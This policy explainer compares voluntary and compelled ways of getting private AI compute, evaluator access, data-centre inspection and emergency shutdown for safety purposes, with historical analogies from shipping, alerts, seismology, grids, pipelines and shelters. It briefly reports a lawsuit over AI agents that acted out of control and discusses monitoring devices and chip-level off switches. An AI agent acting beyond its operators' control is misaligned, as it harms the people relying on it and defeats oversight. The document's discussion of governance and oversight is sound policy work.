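# Voluntary and compelled provision of private compute and facilities for AI safety

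## What are private owners asked to provide, and how can it be obtained?

Companies build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips in warehouse-sized buildings called data centres. Private firms own most of these chips and buildings, and they also hold the models and the internal records of how the models behave. Anyone who wants to study a model's risks, test it before release, monitor its use or stop it in an emergency therefore needs something a company controls. Governments have faced the same problem before with ships, aircraft, shelters, power grids and chemical plants.

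Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run or test AI models. It is measured in chips or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The chips that do most of this processing are called accelerators, and the best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Provision means making compute, premises or internal systems available for a safety purpose, as a gift, under a contract or because the law requires it. The owner may be an AI developer, a cloud company or a data-centre landlord, and these are often three different firms.

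### Who owns the chips and the buildings

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI used roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and Anthropic roughly 1.2 million. Google and Meta, by contrast, each have an AI laboratory inside a parent company with an enormous stock of chips. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, now rents some of its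 capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

The company that owns the chips may not own the building that houses them. At the end of 2025, the largest cloud and internet companies had almost 60% of their data-centre capacity, for AI and all other computing, in buildings they had built and owned, and they leased the rest, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors or data-centre builders share ownership of some AI sites, and that some clusters of chips serve as collateral for loans. An inspector who wanted to enter a single room of accelerators might need the agreement of the developer whose model runs there, the cloud company that owns the chips and the landlord, and a lender might also have an interest.

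### Five kinds of request

The simplest request is for compute for outside safety researchers, who can rarely afford to rent it at scale. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would provide $50 million of compute a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Nvidia will deliver it through cloud companies based in the UK.

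A request can also concern a company's own safety work. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, might reserve a fixed fraction of its chips for research on keeping its models under control. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload, disclose the breakdown and move compute away from capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. In their illustration, capabilities research drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The freed chips could go to safety research, but the shift wouldn't guarantee it.

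Outside evaluators ask for desks, accounts and internal access. At Anthropic, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Inspectors and monitoring devices in a data centre serve another purpose, checking that the chips are doing what their operator claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure physical quantities such as power use. An analyst would then compare the readings with the workloads the operator had declared.

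Finally, a government may want owners to supply capacity, or shut it down, in an emergency. In 2020, owners of supercomputers lent time to COVID-19 researchers. An authority might also tell a data centre to cut off a model that its developer could no longer control. Some proposals would build the off switch into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a chip that would halt by itself after a set amount of computation, but classes the metering this depends on as still needing research, with years of development and then years of hardware replacement to follow. For now, people at the cloud company or the site would have to turn the machines off.

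### The means, in order of force

Seven ways of obtaining any of this run from the gentlest to the most coercive:

1. A gift: the owner hands over compute or access and takes on no duty to continue.
2. A pledge: the owner makes a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In September 2026 six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported; President Trump called it morally binding.
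3. A contract: owner and user agree on terms that either can enforce, for instance how long an evaluator may stay and what the evaluator may publish.
4. A standby contract: the owner receives a reward now for capacity that the other party can call on in an emergency. A cloud company might accept an annual fee for keeping several thousand accelerators ready at a day's notice.
5. A benefit conditional on provision: a government offers something valuable, such as a permit, a subsidy or a place on a list of approved suppliers, only to owners who provide.
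6. A mandate: a standing law obliges the owner to provide and penalises failure.
7. Requisition: in an emergency the government takes the property or its temporary use, normally against payment. In US constitutional law, taking private property for public use requires just compensation.

The boundaries blur in practice. Nvidia's British donation is a pledge until researchers have used the chip-hours, and only then a gift.

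Refusing at the outset has more serious consequences for the owner further along the list, but the order doesn't show how firmly the owner is bound afterwards. A company can freely decline a standby contract, but once it has signed, it may owe capacity for years. A mandate, by contrast, can end quickly. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud companies hosting very large clusters, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is legislation, which is harder to undo. It places extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, on providers of general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

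Legal requirements don't guarantee that authorities get accurate information, either. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules, like the voluntary British approach, relied on compute figures that companies reported about themselves, and that none of the three set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Why "voluntary" is a matter of degree

An owner who faces no legal duty may still have a strong reason to agree, if a refusal would bring on a law or cost it a customer. The reasoning fits in one line. Let *c* be what provision costs the owner. Let *q* be the amount by which refusal raises the probability of a mandate, and *m* the cost of that mandate. Let *r* be the amount by which refusal raises the probability of losing a government contract, and *g* the profit on that contract. An owner who cares about nothing but money should still volunteer whenever

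*c* < *qm* + *rg*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a mandate would cost a company $200 million and that refusing to contribute makes the mandate 20 percentage points more likely. The company then expects to save money by giving away anything up to $40 million, before counting the value of any contract. As the threat of a law fades, *q* falls and the company has reason to offer less. If twenty companies are asked, a single refusal may barely change the odds of legislation, so each has some reason to let the others give.

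In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its internal models and safeguards, a step that is hard to classify as voluntary or compelled. California had just sued the company over incidents in which its AI agents had acted out of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step as one taken "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything." OpenAI's own account falls between these views, since it said that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. No statute required the company to sign, but the lawsuit and its promise at the White House seem to have made it harder not to.

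The Accord is similarly mixed. Its text acknowledges that the measures may one day become law, so the promise is backed by a threat of legal compulsion. That threat is weak because the president who brokered the Accord has resisted new AI safety rules.

Companies can be induced to contribute by the government's role as a customer, even without a threatened law. In October 2026 eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the Genesis Mission, a US federal science programme with no particular focus on safety, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Amazon's cloud division separately offered up to $50 million in credits to federal science agencies and their partners. It will apply the credits to existing contracts, so it already sells to the recipients. Nobody outside the company can tell how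 much of such an offer is public spirit and how much is marketing, but it would be useful to find out what would have happened to a supplier that gave nothing.

### Five features that separate one request from another

Headline figures for the cost of donated compute can mislead, because donors usually value it at what a customer would pay. Chips that would otherwise sit idle cost their owner much less to provide. Giving an evaluator a desk costs a trivial amount of money, and the main burden is the time engineers spend answering questions.

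The length of these arrangements varies widely. Nvidia's donation runs for five years, while the research group Transluce agreed to six weeks in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A treaty that relied on network taps would need them in place for as long as the treaty lasted.

Donated chip-hours reveal almost nothing about the donor's secrets, but an evaluator working inside the company may see a great deal. For this reason, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from METR.

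Legal liability covers the lawsuits and fines that owners might face because of what they provide. For example, a faulty sensor could interrupt a paying customer's work, or someone suing the company could use evidence from an outside report.

An owner may also be able to withdraw without anyone noticing. In a pilot that METR ran with several AI companies in early 2026, any participant could leave silently before it had approved the release of its non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

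In a typical case the requests compare roughly as follows.

| Request | Cost to the owner | Duration | Secrets exposed | Legal liability | Can the owner withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for outside researchers | High, but known in advance | Months to years | Almost none | Low | Yes, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Share of own compute for safety work | High when chips are scarce | Open-ended | Few, unless outsiders check the share | Low | Easily, and often unseen |
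| Desks, accounts and access for evaluators | Low in money, higher in staff time | Weeks to months | Many | Moderate | Usually, on the contract's terms |
| Inspectors or devices in a data centre | Moderate | Years | Potentially many, including customers' | High | With difficulty |
| Emergency supply or shutdown | Low until the call comes, then high | Days to weeks | Few | High, if customers lose service | Hardly, once the emergency has begun |

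The table assumes that no law intervenes. A mandate changes the last column most, and it may also lower liability if the statute shields owners who comply.

### Capacity and access

Private owners may be asked for capacity, meaning processing power that any suitable owner could provide, or for access to something that only one company holds, such as an unreleased model, its training data or logs of the model's behaviour inside the firm. A refusal does less harm when somebody else can supply the same thing.

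The Genesis Mission pledges were mostly of capacity. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. If any one of them had declined, the programme would have been smaller but otherwise much the same. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is not used by the leading developers, so there are many other owners to ask. But one owner's capacity is not always easy to replace with another's. Software written for one maker's chips may need rework before it runs on another's, and very large jobs require thousands of accelerators in one tightly connected cluster. Epoch also expects that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Finding a substitute is harder in an emergency, when it may be needed within hours rather than months.

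Access often has no substitute. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership", and its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". DeepSeek and Qwen have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run and test them. Publishing weights means that testers need computing capacity rather than access from the company, but only for the published models. The weights reveal nothing about the models a company has not released or how its staff handle warnings.

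Private owners are asked for computing capacity to support outside researchers and to supply compute in emergencies. Evaluators need access to models. A company's own safety research needs both, and although other chips could provide the capacity, experiments on an unreleased model can take place only where its developer permits them.

Inspection and shutdown require access to particular buildings, so chips elsewhere are no substitute, but more than one firm may be able to grant that access. A cloud company could cut the power to a cluster without the developer's help. It also already has billing records of chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such signals has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. However, neither the cloud company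 nor the building's landlord can show an evaluator the results of the developer's own tests.

A government can rent chips if no owner donates them, but if a company refuses access to something only it holds, the government has to rely on persuasion or law. This gives such companies bargaining power, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

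## Where has voluntary provision for public safety held?

Public agencies have long relied on private owners with no legal duty to help. Merchant ships report the weather and register for rescue work, American mobile carriers relay emergency warnings, and residents let seismologists bolt instruments to their garage floors. All these arrangements have lasted more than a decade, long enough to show what owners keep providing after their initial interest fades.

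### Ships as weather stations

The Voluntary Observing Ship (VOS) scheme collects weather readings from merchant ships, often in waters with few other instruments. It goes back to an 1853 conference in Brussels, where ten maritime countries agreed on a standard ship's log. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, says that an officer from a national weather service now visits the ship in port, usually installs the instruments free of charge and teaches the crew to take readings. The crew sends the readings ashore over the ship's own equipment, but the owner doesn't pay for the transmission. According to OceanOPS, an international centre that monitors ocean instruments, shipping companies give their observations in return for the instruments, forecasts and warnings.

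The owner's main remaining contribution is crew time. Forecasters use the readings in computer models, to check satellite measurements and to prepare warnings for ships.

The fleet peaked in 1984–85 at about 7,700 ships. NOAA gives a figure of about 7,200 for June 1994 and about 4,000 in its latest estimate. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency that coordinates the scheme, counted 3,045 active ships in March 2015, about 9% fewer than two years before (WMO 2015). The two bodies may count differently, but both show a large and continuing fall.

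NOAA doesn't explain the decline. Owners may have lost interest, crews may have had less time for readings, or weather services may have recruited less. WMO noted that only 19 countries had filed their national reports for 2014 by the deadline, compared with 22 for 2013 and 28 for 2012. Late reports are weak evidence, but they are consistent with governments also putting less effort into the arrangement. A 2019 review, *Ship-Based Contributions to Global Ocean, Weather, and Climate Observing Systems*, found that the field had lacked adequate resources to coordinate data from research vessels and to build consolidated marine datasets. None of these sources show how many owners refused and how many were never asked.

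Coverage is uneven as well. Weather services recruit ships that regularly visit their shores, according to GOOS's *Voluntary Observing Ships (VOS)*. Most reports come from the main routes across the North Atlantic and North Pacific, and few come from the southern oceans, where forecasters have the least data. Because volunteers take readings wherever their business takes them, adding ships on the same routes would not fill these gaps.

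A single large owner can greatly change the number of ships taking part. Willis (2020) reported in *Entire Maersk fleet to assist global research on weather patterns* that the container line Maersk agreed in May 2020 to enrol all 300 ships it owned. That equals about a tenth of the 2015 volunteer fleet, although some of the ships may have been taking part already. If a company of that size left, the volunteer fleet would lose a similar number of ships.

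### Ships that divert to rescues

Amver, the Automated Mutual-Assistance Vessel Rescue System, dates from 1958, according to the trade publication Riviera. The US Coast Guard runs it, but ships of any nationality can join. Participating ships report their positions, and when a vessel is in distress, rescue coordinators ask the most suitable Amver ship nearby to divert.

In 2025 Amver tracked 5,825 ships on an average day, and participating ships rescued 164 people. Owners in Greece earned 1,431 of the 5,277 participation awards, compared with 560 for American owners, so the scheme attracts companies over which the US government has little power. The older figure of about 12,000 participating ships in gCaptain's *Amver enrolled containership rescues 27 fisherman near Guam* probably counts all enrolled ships, at sea or not, so it doesn't imply that participation has fallen.

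Thirteen ships diverted in 2025, about one for every 450 on the daily plot. According to the gCaptain report, the container ship South Islander was 222 kilometres away when it received the request, and it found the fishermen about eight hours later. If all 13 diversions had taken that long, the average across the fleet would have been roughly one minute of sailing per ship that year, or two if the diverted ships also had to sail back. A diversion has a real cost for the ship's owner, but any particular owner is very unlikely to bear it.

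The rewards are small too. Ships earn pennants, blue for the first year, gold for five consecutive years and purple for ten, according to NAMEPA (2026), the marine environment association that hosted the 2026 ceremony. Owners also get some practical protection, since rescuers will have a recent position for a ship that gets into trouble. Many owners stay for years. Digital Watch's *AMVER Awards honour UK maritime companies for search-and-rescue commitment* (2025) reported that the 255 British-operated ships honoured in 2025 had 1,587 years of participation between them. The average is just over six years per ship, though an awards list leaves out ships that quit.

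### What the law of the sea leaves to choice

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires passenger ships of any size, and other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, to carry an automatic identification system, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. However, the convention only commits governments to encourage weather observations.

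It makes sense for weather reporting under the Voluntary Observing Ship (VOS) scheme to be voluntary, because forecasts would get worse but remain useful if half the fleet stopped reporting. There is a stronger case for requiring large ships to broadcast their positions, because one that doesn't is a collision risk to every vessel near it, however many others comply. Compulsion doesn't produce complete coverage, since some crews switch off their transmitters to hide illegal fishing or sanctions-breaking, but they are breaking a rule when they do so, whereas owners are free to ignore VOS.

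SOLAS also affects how far Amver counts as a voluntary scheme. It already requires a master who learns of people in distress at sea to go to them if able. Amver's volunteers agree to report their positions, which makes that duty more likely to fall on them. The scheme is therefore good evidence that owners will share information when doing so is almost no burden, but much weaker evidence that they would divert ships without a legal duty.

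The same distinction applies to requests to AI companies. Donated compute is like weather reports, since safety researchers can do useful work with whatever they are given. Outside testing of unreleased models is closer to ship tracking, because a developer that declines may be the one with the dangerous model.

### Wireless alerts and the duty to tell customers

Wireless Emergency Alerts are short warnings about dangerous weather, missing children and other emergencies that public authorities send to mobile phones in a chosen area. The authorities send each message through a federal system to the mobile carriers, which deliver it to compatible phones. The WARN Act of 2006 left carriers free to participate in whole, in part or not at all, according to an order from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2018).

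Carriers can't decline quietly, though. Under the rules in the FCC's *Commercial Mobile Alert System* (2008), a carrier that opts out, even in part, must give clear and conspicuous notice wherever it sells its phones, and it must also tell its existing subscribers. This choose-or-disclose rule makes refusal expensive without a fine. In the inequality from the previous section, an owner volunteers whenever *c* < *qm* + *rg*, where *c* is the cost of provision and the right-hand side is the expected cost of refusing. The notice adds a term *d*, the profit on customers who leave after reading it:

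*c* < *qm* + *rg* + *d*.

Suppose a carrier has a million customers, earns $100 a year from each and would lose 2% of them by refusing. Then *d* is $2 million a year, and it remains even after Congress loses interest in a mandate and *q* falls to zero. The rule depends on competition. If every carrier refused, customers would have no better alternative and *d* would shrink to almost nothing. The rule also depends on customers reading the notice and caring about what it says.

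Once a carrier joins the alert program, it must follow the FCC's technical and operational requirements (FCC, 2025). Carriers don't always welcome these requirements. In December 2016, their trade association, CTIA, petitioned the FCC to reconsider a set of new alert rules.

Carriers began sending emergency alerts to mobile phones in 2012. By April 2022, according to FCC (2022), 76 carriers were taking part, and 639 emergency agencies had sent 62,819 alerts. The system was credited with 120 recoveries of missing children. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, which serve most American mobile customers, all take part. Telecompetitor, a trade news site, calls participation "voluntary but widespread."

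Most of the known gaps have little to do with carriers refusing:

- Some authorities hesitate to send alerts because they don't understand how the system will perform in their area or lack confidence in it, FCC (2023) found. At that point they could write messages only in English and Spanish.
- Carriers must keep an alert within a tenth of a mile of the target area where this is technically feasible, but Telecompetitor cited an industry estimate that only about 60% of active smartphones supported such precision.
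- The FCC's 2025 order quotes a RAND survey in which 17.5% of American adults with mobile phones had opted out of at least one type of alert.

The voluntary design may have worsened a lack of information about how well the alerts perform. Before a national test, the FCC asked Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T to file voluntary comments on how the test performed on their networks, Radio World reported. The commission later proposed public reporting on the reliability, speed and accuracy of alerts. The industry sees less need for change. In a 2025 FCC review, the telecoms standards body ATIS (2025) cited a carriers' association's view that the alert systems had met or exceeded expectations. The carriers have an interest in saying so because they would have to pay for stricter rules, but the record of use gives them some support.

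It's hard to know how much of this is due to the notice rule, because nobody has run the American system without it. Carriers also depend on the FCC for licences and had other reasons to please it.

### Seismographs in the garage

Seismologists want instruments close to the buildings that earthquakes damage, which means putting them on other people's property. In the NetQuakes programme, the US Geological Survey (USGS) places shoebox-sized seismographs in homes, businesses and schools. The USGS's *Agreement To Participate In NetQuakes Seismic Monitoring* gives the agency a licence to enter at reasonable times, after notice. The owner donates electricity and internet access, changes batteries when asked and allows the agency to publish the instrument's location. Either side can end the agreement for any reason on 15 days' notice, and the agency must then remove the equipment and repair the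 site.

The instrument draws about 3 watts, and USGS estimates the electricity costs roughly 26 cents a month. Installation takes around two hours and leaves a half-inch hole in a concrete floor. The batteries need changing about every three years. The terms are least generous on liability, because federal law forbids the agency to indemnify the owner, who would have to bring a claim under the statute that covers negligence by federal employees.

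Hosts disclose very little, unlike an AI company that admits an evaluator. The agreement restricts the monitoring to earthquake research and bars the agency from investigating other conditions at the site or touching other devices on the owner's network.

Stations that feed the West Coast's earthquake early-warning system need a longer commitment. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Site Access Agreement for Seismic Monitoring* (2020) renews automatically every five years, but either party may leave on 90 days' notice, so in practice an owner is committed for only 90 days at a time. The university that signs for the network reimburses owners for damage its staff cause through negligence. Public owners use the same form, and the small city of McCleary, Washington, was one signatory.

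According to USGS, NetQuakes had hundreds of hosts by 2012 and more applicants than it could supply with instruments. USGS now says it can't buy more, but it still collects the names of people who would like one. The programme has therefore been limited by money for equipment rather than by a lack of willing hosts.

There is no clean measure of how often hosts leave. The best approximation comes from the Community Seismic Network in southern California. *Comparison of Ground Motions from CSN Instruments and Proximate Sensors* (Stewart, Mohammad and colleagues, 2023) lists 769 station locations in use and 339 that the network had shut down, or 31% of the total. The paper gives no reasons for the closures, but at least some reflect a change of design. Until about 2014, most sensors plugged into volunteers' own computers, and the hosts decided where to put them. The network has since replaced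 that arrangement with stand-alone devices installed by its field engineers.

The network also came to rely on a different kind of owner. Its early sensors sat in volunteers' homes around Pasadena, but the team turned to Los Angeles public schools to extend its reach, according to Caltech's *Schools Help Researchers Understand Quakes*. By 2021, about 400 campuses of one school district had sensors (Kohler, 2021, *The Community Seismic Network for Dense, Continuous Monitoring*). By 2023, the network covered all the district's schools and had more than 1,200 stations (Clayton, Kohler and colleagues, 2023, *Community Seismic Network (CSN)*). Stewart and colleagues found that over 95% of the sensors' horizontal components successfully recorded two large earthquakes in 2019.

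UNAVCO, a consortium that operated GPS stations to measure ground movement, logged more than a hundred station closures between mid-May 2017 and March 2023 and attributed three to landowners. Three is a minimum, because most entries give no reason for the closure. The largest network it ran had 1,100 GPS stations, according to UNAVCO's *PBO Networks Monitoring*. In one of the three cases, new owners wanted the station removed. In another, the landowner needed room for irrigation lines in her hay field and was willing to have the station moved. Neither of these owners seems to have objected to the science.

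### What the schemes share

Taking part is usually a small burden, owners can leave easily, and most of them get something back. Refusing also gives an owner little advantage over competitors. Householders have no competitors, and a shipping line that skips its weather reports saves only a few minutes of crew time. Mobile carriers might have saved money by not sending alerts, but the notice rule meant that opting out could lose them customers.

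The VOS scheme, the weakest of these cases, seems to meet all four conditions, yet its fleet still fell by almost half. One reason may be that an owner who drops out loses the instruments but still gets the better forecasts, which reach every ship, including those that never report. However favourable its terms, the scheme also needs people to visit ships, repair equipment and recruit replacements for vessels that are scrapped or sold. NetQuakes shows that willing owners are of limited use to an agency that can't afford the instruments. A programme of donated compute would likewise need a budget for the people who receive and use it.

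The school sensors and the Maersk enrolment suggest that one large institution is easier to sign up than hundreds of small owners. Five companies own most AI compute, so an organiser would need only a few agreements, but one company's departure could remove a large part of the supply.

### Goodwill or a trivial burden?

Goodwill clearly plays a part. Nobody pays NetQuakes hosts, and a seismograph in the garage doesn't protect the household from an earthquake, yet people kept applying after the instruments had run out. But hosting costs only $3 a year, so the programme doesn't show whether people would still volunteer if it cost them much more.

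Studies of volunteers who do more work give some evidence of why people stay or quit. *Retention and efficacy of citizen scientist volunteers* (Reyna and Rollins, 2017) surveyed people who had dropped out of a quail-monitoring project, and 74.3% said it had required too much time and work. The paper recommended short tasks, and stipends for large, laborious projects. However, *Never Too Old, Cold or Dry to Watch the Sky* (2017), a study of people who measure rainfall at home, found that age significantly predicted who stayed and that the difficulty of the task had only a small effect. Both studies concern hobbyists, so their findings may not apply to companies, which answer to shareholders.

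Wireless alerts are the best test of whether voluntary provision holds when the burden on companies is heavier. Carriers have to build the service into their networks and meet technical standards, which the FCC has tightened over their trade association's objections. Dozens were still taking part ten years after the launch, but by law, any carrier that left had to tell its customers. Airlines that keep aircraft on call for the US military take on an even larger obligation, and the government gives them business in return. Among these cases, owners took on more than a trivial burden only where refusing had a downside or accepting brought a reward.

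## Where has voluntary provision failed, and what replaced it?

Power companies, pipeline operators and landlords in the United States took on safety tasks much more demanding than hosting a seismograph, and for years no authority could penalise them for neglecting them. After two disasters, the government made the rules for grids and pipelines binding. American fallout shelters stayed voluntary, but Switzerland made shelters compulsory in the same decade. Security at chemical plants became voluntary again in 2023, when Congress let a binding programme expire.

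### The power grid before and after 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), set up by the power industry, had standards meant to prevent such a blackout but no legal power to fine companies that ignored them. A joint American and Canadian inquiry identified seven violations of these voluntary standards (U.S. Department of Energy, 2004).

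Some causes were mundane. Companies had not trimmed trees adequately, operators did not understand their own systems well enough or know what was happening on them, and the regional coordinators lacked good diagnostic tools. The investigators found these causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, so the industry had already had several warnings as well as written rules.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force told the two countries' leaders in its final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), that the blackout could have been prevented. It first called for mandatory compliance, with substantial penalties. It also called for NERC's funding to be made independent of the companies NERC oversees, as ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported. Relying on its members for money gave NERC a reason to be lenient with them.

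Congress made grid reliability standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first standards took legal effect in June 2007. NERC still writes and enforces the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now approves them and oversees enforcement. Penalties can reach $1 million a day for each violation.

The Task Force was confident in its later *Final Report on Implementation of Recommendations* that the new framework would make electricity more reliable, though it accepted that nobody could rule out another blackout. This forecast is hard to verify because very large blackouts are rare. If one on the scale of 2003 happens every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the next 20 years would be *e*^(−20/25), or about 45%, even if the law achieved nothing. Counting violations wouldn't show whether reliability had improved either, because auditors with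 legal powers will find breaches that nobody recorded before.

### Pipeline guidelines and the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. The 2001 law that created it allowed it to issue binding regulations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security* explains, but it relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines for almost two decades. Its authority was a backstop, a legal power held in reserve in case voluntary provision falls short. Operators had little reason to fear a regulation after so many years without one.

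The pipeline industry maintained that companies already ran effective security programmes and needed no regulation. A managing director of the American Gas Association also argued, in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Pipeline Watchdog Has 6 Staff, No Cybersecurity Regulations*, that voluntary guidelines are a floor but "mandates provide a ceiling". She said a compulsory scheme is obsolete as soon as it is developed.

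Voluntary guidelines can go out of date, just as rules can. TSA issued its guidelines in 2011 and updated them in March 2018, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019). GAO (2019), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that TSA had no process for deciding when to update them. TSA also had little ability to check who followed them, since it had only one qualified inspector in 2014. Its definition of a critical facility, which determined where companies should take extra precautions, was unclear.

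In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial took some systems offline to contain the attack and temporarily stopped all its pipelines. They carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to the trade site Industrial Cyber.

TSA issued its first binding pipeline directive on 27 May. The companies it had identified as critical had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*. A second directive in July required specific technical protections. Operators complained that it was too prescriptive and its deadlines too short. In July 2022, TSA replaced it with a version that set required outcomes and gave companies more freedom over how to achieve them.

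The revision partly met the gas association's objection, but it also made inspection harder. Almost anyone can check whether a company reset its passwords by a certain date, but an inspector needs to understand the pipeline and its control systems to judge whether a company's own plan would keep fuel flowing during an attack.

It's hard to tell how much safer the directives have made pipelines. Operators now have to report incidents, so officials may hear of more attacks even if the true number falls.

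### Fallout shelters in the United States and Switzerland

Shelters are the closest comparison for private premises, because owners had to set aside part of a building for a danger that might never come. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed a long-term programme to protect Americans from radioactive fallout. Engineers surveyed buildings for rooms with enough shielding, and civil defence officials asked the owners to sign a licence. Owners who signed received no government payment for the space and agreed to let the public in during an emergency, display a sign, store supplies and admit inspectors.

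By November 1963, engineers had found shelter places for 104 million people. The Department of Defense (1963) expected owners to agree to the use of 70 million of these places. Owners had licensed about 54 million so far, and officials had fully or partly stocked 26 million with food, water containers and medical kits.

The programme kept growing for several years. GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971) reported that 194.8 million places had been found by June 1970, and that owners had licensed 127.8 million of them. The other 34% were unlicensed, close to the third that planners in 1963 had assumed they would not get. Not every unlicensed place reflected a refusal, but the planners seem to have estimated owners' willingness fairly well.

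Elmer Staats, who headed GAO, reported in *Civil Defense* (1977) that most owners who refused wanted to keep the space for storage. Others had security problems in their buildings or little sympathy for the programme. The supplies took up a lot of room even in peacetime. The government's standard was 14 quarts of water per person, so a basement for 500 people had to hold about 6,600 litres of water as well as the food.

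By 1977 about half of the shelters engineers had identified nationwide were unlicensed. In each of the three states for which Staats gave figures (California, Massachusetts and New York), owners had licensed fewer than four in ten. GAO's earlier figures counted places rather than buildings, so the difference doesn't prove that owners had withdrawn. Large buildings may have been more likely to have a licence.

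In the early 1960s the government distributed about 165,000 tons of shelter supplies, worth $122 million, but it later stopped stocking shelters for lack of money. By 1977 most of the food was rancid, though still edible, and federal officials no longer knew how many shelters held any supplies. Auditors found nothing in a shelter at the former Boston Naval Shipyard that was supposed to have stocks for more than 24,000 people. The Navy had failed to tell the city's civil defence director that the supplies had been removed.

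The voluntary programme also couldn't put shelters where people needed them. GAO reported in 1971 that major cities had 2.5 shelter places per person and other areas had fewer than 0.4, because most buildings with enough shielding were in city centres. Civil defence officials asked for $2.5 million and then $1.5 million to test paying owners about $10 per place to include shelters in new buildings, but Congress funded neither request.

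Switzerland adopted its first shelter rules in October 1963. By 2006 it had 8.6 million shelter places, enough for 114% of its population, according to Swissinfo. BABS, the Swiss civil protection office, says in *Shelters for the population* that anyone who builds homes in a municipality with too few places must now also build, equip and maintain a shelter. A builder who doesn't provide one, perhaps because the area already has enough, pays 1,400 Swiss francs per place into a fund for public shelters and renovation.

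Swiss owners must admit inspectors at least once every ten years and be able to get the shelter ready within five days. They can otherwise use it as a cellar, workshop or storeroom, which largely avoids the conflict over storage that deterred many American owners.

Switzerland subsidised private shelters as well as requiring them. According to Staats, owners received at least 70% of the cost. The country was spending $3 to $5 per person on civil defence, about ten times as much as the United States. The American programme lacked both this funding and the power to compel, so the comparison can't show how many shelters the Swiss law would have produced without subsidies.

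| | United States, voluntary | Switzerland, compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 194.8 million found and 127.8 million licensed by 1970 | 8.6 million by 2006 |
| Places compared with population | Licensed places for about 63% | 114% |
| Equipment | 103.4 million places stocked by 1970, with most of the food rancid by 1977 | Beds and dry toilets required since 1987, but missing from many public shelters |
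| Inspection | Local officials made few | At least every ten years |
| Cost per place | $1.20 to find and $2.42 to stock (1963 prices) | CHF 1,400 more than an ordinary cellar (2025 estimate) |
| Who paid | The government, while the owner gave the space | Now the owner, but mostly the state in the 1970s |

Finding and stocking an American shelter place cost $3.62, or roughly $40 in today's money. The cost was low because the building already existed and needed to protect people only against fallout, whereas a Swiss shelter has reinforced concrete walls, blast doors and filtered air. The US Defense Department estimated that fallout shelters in new buildings would cost $22.40 per place, about $240 today, which was still far below the Swiss figure.

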